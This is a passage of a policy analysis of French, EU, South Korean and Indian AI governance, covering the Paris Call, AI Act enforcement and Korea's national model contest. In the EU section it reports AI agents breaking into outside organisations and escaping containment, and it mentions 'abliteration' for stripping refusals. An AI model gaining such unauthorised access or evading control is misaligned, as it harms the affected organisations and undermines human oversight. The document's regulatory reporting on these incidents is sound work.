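France hosted the AI Action Summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, but Macron gave it a different purpose. Chatham House quotes him describing AI as "a question of sovereignty and strategic self-determination" and saying there is "no such thing as happy vassalage". He announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and on the eve of the summit he encouraged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot.

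At the 2025 Paris AI summit, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain thought the text was too vague on global governance and did not address national security enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity to deal with the risks. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the hosts did little to press those that had missed the deadline, including Mistral.

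Ten days before the summit, the government opened INESIA, a national institute for evaluating the safety and security of AI. Its four members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state team that analyses digital platforms (LNE, 2025). Its mission is to coordinate existing bodies (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). The government called it a first in Europe (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, 2025), although Britain's institute had opened more than a year earlier.

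INESIA's members bring useful experience. LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, in areas such as language, images and robotics, and ANSSI ran a cyber exercise on AI systems for the summit (ANSSI, 2025). In 2026 Inria started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is a respectable sum for a research grant, but far smaller than the starting budget of AISI's predecessor.

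Britain has more access to foreign models than France does. Anthropic's list of Fable's testers included Britain but not France, and no frontier developer has publicly credited INESIA with a change to a safeguard. French testers may have worked confidentially, but Britain probably leads because it started earlier and spends more on testers.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows that Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day.

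The first list had ten companies, the largest being OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face were among the others. The Dutch list has nine, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised that developers would disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation and maintain the means to shut a model down. Companies and governments would share warnings of serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels.

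The shutdown promise goes furthest, because it covers models during training and internal use, before any customer or outside tester has seen them. However, it applies only to operations "within their control". Anthropic can switch off Claude, but Mistral cannot switch off copies of Large 4 that other people have downloaded.

The promise on testing is looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The text does not require the evaluation to happen before release or specify which evaluators get access first. Weeks earlier, the White House had asked for American agencies to see new models before British testers. Saillofest (2026), in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*, had described that request as a refusal of independent evaluation.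 A developer could comply with the same request again without breaching the Call.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked effective enforcement. No body checks compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. The Call also sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, such as a dangerous ability that would oblige a company to stop. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but for OpenAI and Anthropic the most important of those authorities is American. After less than a month, there is no sign that either company has changed a test, a safeguard or a release because of the Call, but it is too early to conclude much from this.

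### Diplomacy before Mistral

France was organising this kind of agreement years before it had a national developer. In November 2018 Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration for governments and companies. In 2019 he and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, brought governments and technology companies together in the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online. In 2020 France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI. None of these initiatives can be a result of France having Mistral, and the 2026 Call closely follows the 2018 one, including in its name and its launch around the Paris Peace Forum.

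France also held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. At the same Peace Forum, dozens of countries signed a separate French-led declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). A French language model would probably have added little to France's ability to bring those countries together. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea organised.

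When Macron asks American executives to accept a commitment, he can still show that Mistral, a French company, has accepted it too. Most hosts can't do this, and it makes the request harder to portray as an attack on foreign competitors. That might help with a demanding text, but it mattered less in November, when the commitments were so mild that companies gave up little by signing.

The company's interests may have had more effect on the wording. The Call acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, but also the need to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. The clause does not commit signatories to testing, before they release a model's weights, how easily users can remove its safeguards. Mistral had published Large 4's weights 11 days earlier and would have had to run such tests on its next model. So would Cohere and Black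 Forest Labs, which also publish weights. Nothing public shows which signatory asked for the softer language.

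## The European Union: legal duties on foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act, which France tried to soften in 2023, applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. It is a law backed by fines, whereas the Paris Call relies on voluntary compliance. The EU has no frontier model to bargain with, so its influence has to come from its market. This makes it a useful comparison for countries that are funding their own models.

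### The Act and its code of practice

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

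The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk, and the Commission can designate others. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

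Few models had reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations when lawmakers settled on it in 2023. OpenAI could perform that many operations in a few hours with the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold ten times higher. The European threshold therefore covers some developers well behind the frontier, but it also makes it hard for a frontier developer to argue that its model is too small to be covered.

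The Act leaves the details of adequate testing to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept from threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. It then tests the model and must not go ahead if the risk is too high. Around the time of release, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The chapter normally requires outside evaluators. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

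Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can choose how to show that it complies. Schwab and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the most detailed safety rules therefore bind only the companies that accepted them. The EU has since given up the power to extend a code to everyone. Even signatories cannot count on the Commission treating them as compliant, because the Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow formal technical standards, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

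### The powers that began in August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and, if their answers are insufficient, evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

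Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can ask for its weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging so that it cannot watch what they test. These terms are much better for evaluators than AISI's.

The Commission can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer can be fined just for refusing to give the Commission access to its model.

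The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Agence Europe reported in June that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. Britain's institute had a team of similar size two years earlier. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has hired outside help, including METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, to look for signs that a model could escape human control. Contractors can help with a particular evaluation, but the AI Office still needs its own staff to judge the results and defend a decision in court.

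### The first requests for information

Within a month, the AI Office took its first formal action by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak reported (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Such requests are a preliminary step, and a formal investigation may or may not follow, according to The Star (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

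The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern more serious events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which sent formal requests after judging the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report.

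The Commission confirmed these requests in November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it had asked the companies to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Members of the panel supplied some of the questions. The answers could give European officials a fuller list of escapes than the public has. Companies risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers, which is a reason to trust the answers somewhat more than a voluntary account.

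It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of that exemption. The Commission could reply that an agent inside another company's systems is no longer confined to a laboratory, or that a company's failure to contain one model is evidence about how it manages the risks of the models it already sells. If the lawyers are right, the Act lets the EU regulate models only once they are on the market, and some of the worst accidents may happen before then.

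There is no sign so far that the AI Office has fined a frontier developer, forced one to hand over a model, or blocked a release. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must give companies at least 21 days just to answer its preliminary findings.

### Five months to get Mythos

The EU first sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model before it had the power to require it. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that AISI published cyber tests of the model within six days. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI, however, had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* interpreted the offer as a sign of how much European regulators depended on companies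 volunteering access.

Thirty members of the European Parliament called that month for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesman said that once the powers began in August, the EU would make sure it received Mythos if needed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join the programme through which selected organisations were testing the model.

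ENISA then had to wait until September. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. On 12 June the American order cut off foreign users, which may have caused some of the delay. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, selected partners had had it for three months and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

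The coming powers may have helped secure Anthropic's offer, which came a few weeks after the spokesman's warning. But the Commission has not said whether they did, and OpenAI offered access when nobody could compel it to. ENISA did not get either model before release. It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received, or what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

The AI Office might have had trouble demanding access to Mythos, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* questions whether the Act clearly covers a model that is unavailable in the EU, even if someone uses it to hack European systems. But Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Europeans can buy, so the AI Office could probably have learned much the same by asking for access to Fable without its safeguards.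 It would be harder to get access from a company that kept its most capable model for American customers or its own researchers.

### What developers have changed

Safety frameworks are the most visible practice that the code requires, but most of the published ones can't be attributed to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the code existed, and SB 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish them anyway. A better test of the code's effect would be a company like Mistral, which signed it after missing the deadline for publishing a framework that it had accepted in Seoul. But signatories need not publish their full frameworks, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much the company changed.

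In January 2026, before enforcement began, leading commercial developers had published only broad descriptions of their training data sources, although the duty already applied to new models, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. This suggests that a legal duty without an enforcer changes little. If developers publish fuller summaries after August 2026, the improvement would be fairly easy to attribute to the Commission's new powers.

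Incident reporting offers somewhat better evidence of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents about the summer's escapes, then received formal questions about what they had changed. However, both companies also published accounts of the incidents, and they had strong reasons of their own to improve containment. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI credited government testers with changes to their classifiers. No safeguard in the public record can be attributed as clearly to the AI Office.

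Late European releases are weak evidence too. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of unpredictable regulation, but the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU more than two months after its American launch in December 2024, but it was also late in Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. In any case, a delay makes a model safer only if the developer uses the time to improve it, rather than releasing the same model it has been selling in America.

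### Which safety measures spread beyond Europe

The EU hopes its rules will have a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European standards everywhere because running two systems costs more. Its data protection law, the GDPR, worked partly this way. Companies rebuilt how they stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether this will happen with AI. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork, because a second set of documents costs little compared with building the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception if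 European rules come early enough to affect how developers build them.

Both arguments are right about some measures.

| Measure | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes, by not sharing them elsewhere |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, by switching them on according to the user's location |
| Refusals trained into the model | Only by maintaining a second version |
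| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the results apply to the same model everywhere |
| Protecting weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief can use stolen weights anywhere |

The testing and security duties are therefore the most likely to benefit people outside Europe. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability while preparing its European report will still know about it when launching in Brazil, though it could add a filter only where the law requires one. Frontier developers already did much of this testing before they signed the code, so its main worldwide effect on them may be to stop them from quietly dropping a test when competition gets tougher. That would be valuable but nearly impossible to observe.

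### Few countries have copied the model rules

European rules could also spread if other legislatures copied them. Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India and Canada. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, recorded when they had confirmed that a provision was absent, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction.

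Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and ninety involved developers or other organisations assessing themselves. Most did not specify what result would count as a failure.

According to the paper's detailed findings, both the EU and South Korea, under Article 30 of its AI law, place a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, although the abstract describes the EU as the only jurisdiction that does. The EU differs more clearly in enforcement. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

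Several countries have borrowed the Act's category of high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding evaluation duties, but none has passed. Chile's bill closely follows the EU's law, and two experts on the country said they did not expect it to go further in its present form.

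The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for variety, so the results may not hold for other countries. They counted one provision per section of a document, so the counts reflect how much a government has written more than how demanding its rules are. They also based their four categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The main limitation is that they studied what the rules require, not whether companies follow them.

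### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht thinks this whole route is failing because, when a rule becomes expensive, a frontier developer can ask the American government for help, and European leaders who fear retaliation will back down. Leicht accepts, however, that the Act's weaknesses affect the general-purpose rules least, and calls the code's safety chapter "very effective" as a way to implement them.

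Leicht believes foreign regulation works best when officials can settle it quietly and companies comply before politicians take an interest. The GDPR benefited from those conditions, but AI is now a matter of national strategy, and the US government watches anyone who tries to regulate American companies. Leicht also doubts that the European transparency rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. American safety advocates have to answer the charge that they are importing European ideas.

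That last drawback may be real, but it did not prevent American legislation. California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months after the EU published its code. SB 53 also lacks the powers most useful to Europeans, because it does not let the AI Office inspect a model's weights or keep the model off the European market. If Congress overrode state AI laws, the European duties would remain.

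Leicht was writing before the enforcement powers began, and the AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, about their worst accidents. This is modest evidence against the prediction that enforcement would stall. But answering questions is a small burden, and Leicht's claim is about rules that burden developers heavily. The Commission has also agreed to weaken parts of the Act, citing competitiveness, as The Next Web notes. When it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs.

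Leicht would rather European governments spend their political capital on defences against AI misuse and on building the economic strength that might let them influence AI development again. But defence and regulation overlap, since ENISA can use what it learns from Mythos to help protect European networks. The newsletter reports a proposal by Farrell to combine British technical expertise with European legal power. The AI Office has a legal right to demand access to models, which AISI lacks, but it has fewer testers with experience of frontier models than AISI does.

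The law has not yet faced an American objection like the one that interrupted AISI's access in September. If the AI Office demanded the weights of a new Claude model and the White House forbade Anthropic to provide them, the company would have to risk either a European fine or criminal charges at home. It would probably obey the White House. But losing its European sales would hurt it more than losing its British ones, so it would have a strong reason to press both sides for a compromise, perhaps one in which European officials test the model on the company's premises. For this pressure to work, the Commission would have to be willing to keep European businesses from using one of the best models available until a compromise was reached.

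## South Korea: a state competition to build national models

South Korea pays companies to train national models, and since January 2026 it has had an AI law that applies to foreign developers. The government provides chips and data through a contest that eliminates the weakest teams. The science ministry has published the scores, so it is fairly easy to check what the funding has produced.

### Entrants, rounds and eliminations

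The government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It drew 15 applicants, according to Kan, Wang and Patel's *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026). In August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists Kakao, KT and the start-up Motif Technologies among the rejected applicants.

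For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Estimates of the project's total budget range from 200 billion won ($136 million) in The Korea Times (2025) to $350 million in Kan and colleagues. OpenAI committed more than 100 times the higher estimate to computing for 2026 alone.

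The goal was a model that performs at least 95% as well as the best global models from the previous six months, as 이 (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The target therefore rises whenever an American or Chinese company releases a better model.

Benchmarks count for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI, which came last, and Naver Cloud, which had used foreign components. It then held an extra call for applicants and gave the vacant place to Motif, which has fewer than 30 staff. In August it eliminated Motif too. The ministry published the full scores nine days later, at Motif's request (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

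| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry stopped funding Motif, which had the best benchmark score but the worst ratings from both experts and users. Kan and colleagues object that users knew whose model they were testing and may have favoured famous companies, and that experts scored vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact", which suit large firms. The ministry replies that it agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand. Rewarding usefulness over benchmark performance makes sense if the aim is to spread AI through Korean industry, but not if it is to approach the frontier.

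The third round began in September 2026, and the ministry plans to choose two finalists in mid-February 2027.

### The dispute over foreign components

Naver Cloud lost its place because its model included encoders from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate neural network that converts images or sound into a form the main language model can process. The ministry had been unclear about what teams could borrow. It decided only after they had submitted their models that they could copy the design of a foreign network but had to train every component themselves from scratch. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The evaluators did not consider this explanation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

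Borrowed encoders create fairly mild dependence because Alibaba could not take them back, though they may contain hidden flaws. The ministry's rule also makes engineers practise every stage of training, which could help a government that later wants to hire them as testers.

However, the rule does not cover chips. The teams train on chips from Nvidia, whose exports the US government can restrict. Two Korean companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, make AI chips, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia in software, scale and availability. A team could build every part of its model from scratch and still struggle to train a larger one if the US government stopped Nvidia from selling to Korea.

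### Korean models against Chinese and American ones

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The ministry said this put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). Motif 3 also scored well ahead of the best American open-weight models of the time, though Amazon has since released a stronger one. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million, including experiments. This is good evidence that a small team can get fairly close to the leading open-weight models without a frontier developer's budget.

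The teams still in the contest have weaker models. Upstage's model scored about ten points below Motif's on the same index, and the models from LG and SK Telecom scored lower still. Kan and colleagues say that a gap of ten points almost always means a step change in ability, like the one from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

Official accounts of Korea's progress vary. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed and that Korea was one of the three leading AI powers. On the same day, Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap was still large. Ministers also cite Stanford University's count of notable AI models, in which Korea comes third, though the number of models a country produces is weak evidence of their quality. Stanford raised Korea's total from five to eight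 after the ministry asked it to check again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon acknowledged in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). Some ministries may refuse Chinese software, but much of Korean industry evidently doesn't. Those companies already have a Chinese alternative to American models, so a Korean model would strengthen their position only if it were better than the Chinese one.

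### A second project, ten times larger

The government now accepts that the contest will not produce a frontier model. Ministers say Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos in April 2026 changed the competition, and Ryu said 1,000 chips per team was not enough to keep up. The government will therefore start a separate frontier project in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest will pay for training data. On 2 December parliament passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for a top-tier domestic model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

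The state will take shares in the project instead of giving grants, and companies must match its investment. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that an opposition lawmaker put the private contribution at 11 trillion won and worried that the government would press companies to pay it. With that contribution, the total would be about $12 billion, a quarter of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026. Even if each new chip matched ten H100s, the cluster would have only about 6% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

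Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with American companies, but he thought the money could produce something close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) describes the higher goal of overtaking the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. The difference matters for bargaining because OpenAI's Korean customers can already download Moonshot's Kimi.

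A successful frontier model could also make the first project redundant. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

### Safety testing in the contest

Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, after hosting that year's safety summit in Seoul. The contest was a good opportunity to use the institute, since every team needed the ministry's approval to keep its chips. But the published scores include no separate mark for safety. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but it is unclear which tests the institute ran on the four models, or whether a bad result could have eliminated a team.

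All four teams published their weights in July, before the ministry announced the results. If evaluators later found a dangerous ability, nobody could recall the model. Stricter contest rules could have required teams to pass the institute's tests before publication. This would have given the government real influence over releases, though only those of Korean companies.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under its enforcement decree, the main safety duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other conditions. This compute threshold is ten times the European one and the same as California's. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, the ministry said it would not impose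 fines for at least a year.

The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A lawyer's column, 이 (2026), *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains how the government hopes to enforce this. A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $740 million);
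- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won;
- it averaged at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year;
- it has already received a certain type of fine under the Act.

The representative submits the safety results, and the law treats the representative's violations as the developer's own. A company that fails to appoint one faces a fixed fine of 20 million won, about $15,000. The Act caps other fines at 30 million won, far below the European maximum. Fines this small would be negligible for OpenAI, so the law could affect its conduct only through its wish to stay on good terms with the government and its customers.

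No frontier developer has publicly linked a change in its tests, safeguards or releases to the Korean law. The grace period partly explains this, but any effect may be just as hard to see after the period ends. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already assess the risks of their largest models under the European code and Californian law, so they could send Korea much the same information. The ministry might still learn something that is not public.

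In August, Kim Sung-won and nine other legislators proposed amending the Act to let the state designate and manage high-risk models, arguing that the law lacks a separate safety regime for them, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Parliament has amended the Act to promote AI, and since July public bodies have had to give AI products priority consideration, as Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports.

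The Act may soon affect the government's own project. Motif 3 was probably well below the threshold, but 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. The science ministry would then supervise the safety of a model in which the state owns shares. That could tempt the government to regulate the project leniently, much as France resisted European rules that would have bound Mistral.

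### What Korea offers American developers

In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the science ministry that covered possible data centres outside the Seoul region. At the same time, Samsung and SK agreed to supply memory chips for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The announcement did not include early access to models or a role for Korea's safety institute. Anthropic said that month that it would open an office in Seoul, which was mainly meant to serve Korean customers.

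Korea therefore has customers, chips and electricity that American developers want. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users there in April 2026, nearly half the population, according to *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (이, 2026). Korean companies also plan 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, and Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of that capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. The government could ask for pre-deployment testing in return for permits and electricity, but there is no sign that it has. A national model would add little to this offer, since developers want these things whether or not Korea has one.

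### The steel precedent

Supporters of national models can point to Korea's steel industry as a precedent. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, reports that in 1969 the World Bank advised Korea against making steel. The country had no iron ore reserves and little domestic demand, and Japan, its largest nearby market, already had the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel. The US Export-Import Bank then refused to lend to POSCO, the planned state steelmaker. By 1985 POSCO was making steel more cheaply than Nippon Steel.

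The essay's lesson about "dynamic comparative advantage" is that a country can create strengths by investing in them, so its present weaknesses are a poor guide to what it should attempt. Motif gives this some support, since few people would have expected such a small company to overtake Nvidia's open model. Korea also now has the capital, engineers and large electronics industry that it lacked when it founded POSCO.

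But POSCO had time to catch up. Over the 16 years it took, a good steel mill stayed useful, and customers would buy slightly worse steel if it was cheaper. A model can lose its value within months, and Korean developers have to compete with Chinese models that are free to download. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", so the government needs to say what it is aiming for.

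POSCO also had help from Japan, a leader in steel, which supplied money and engineering for its first mill. Anyone could buy and examine Japanese steel. A steelmaker earns nothing from steel it doesn't sell, but an AI developer can use a model it never sells to build the next one. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling general access to their most capable models. A latecomer would then find it harder to learn from those models, or even to know how far behind it was. But a domestic model would also become more valuable to Korea, because it would have less to buy.

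The essay itself proposes that governments keep seeking access to American frontier models while building national ones as a fallback that improves on the best open models. This would improve their bargaining position and might put pressure on American prices. The essay does not claim that a fallback would let a government change how Anthropic tests its models.

POSCO's later history suggests how a latecomer might gain that kind of influence. By 1986 it had methods that US Steel wanted, so the two companies formed a joint venture to modernise an American mill. A Korean developer could similarly influence American practice if it invented a better safeguard or a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour. But the contest gives teams little reason to try, since they earn points mainly for performance and usefulness.

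## India: subsidised models and a very large market

South Korea wants a model close to the best open-weight ones. India has spread a smaller sum over more companies, most of which build for speakers of Indian languages rather than to compete with OpenAI. But India also has 1.4 billion people, whom American developers want as customers. It has no law comparable to the EU's binding rules for AI models, so it is a good test of what a large market can achieve by itself.

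### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion. Chatham House puts the cost of India's strategy at $1.25 billion, a fortieth of what OpenAI committed to computing for 2026 alone. The Indian budget also has to pay for datasets, training courses, finance for start-ups and the Safe & Trusted AI programme.

The government relies on private companies for most of the computing. They bid to supply chips, and the government subsidises the time that start-ups and researchers spend on them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies have won bids, including Jio Platforms and Tata Communications. The first round brought in 18,693 chips, equivalent to about 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The lowest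 bid for an H100 was around ₹140 ($1.50) an hour, and start-ups may pay less because of the subsidy.

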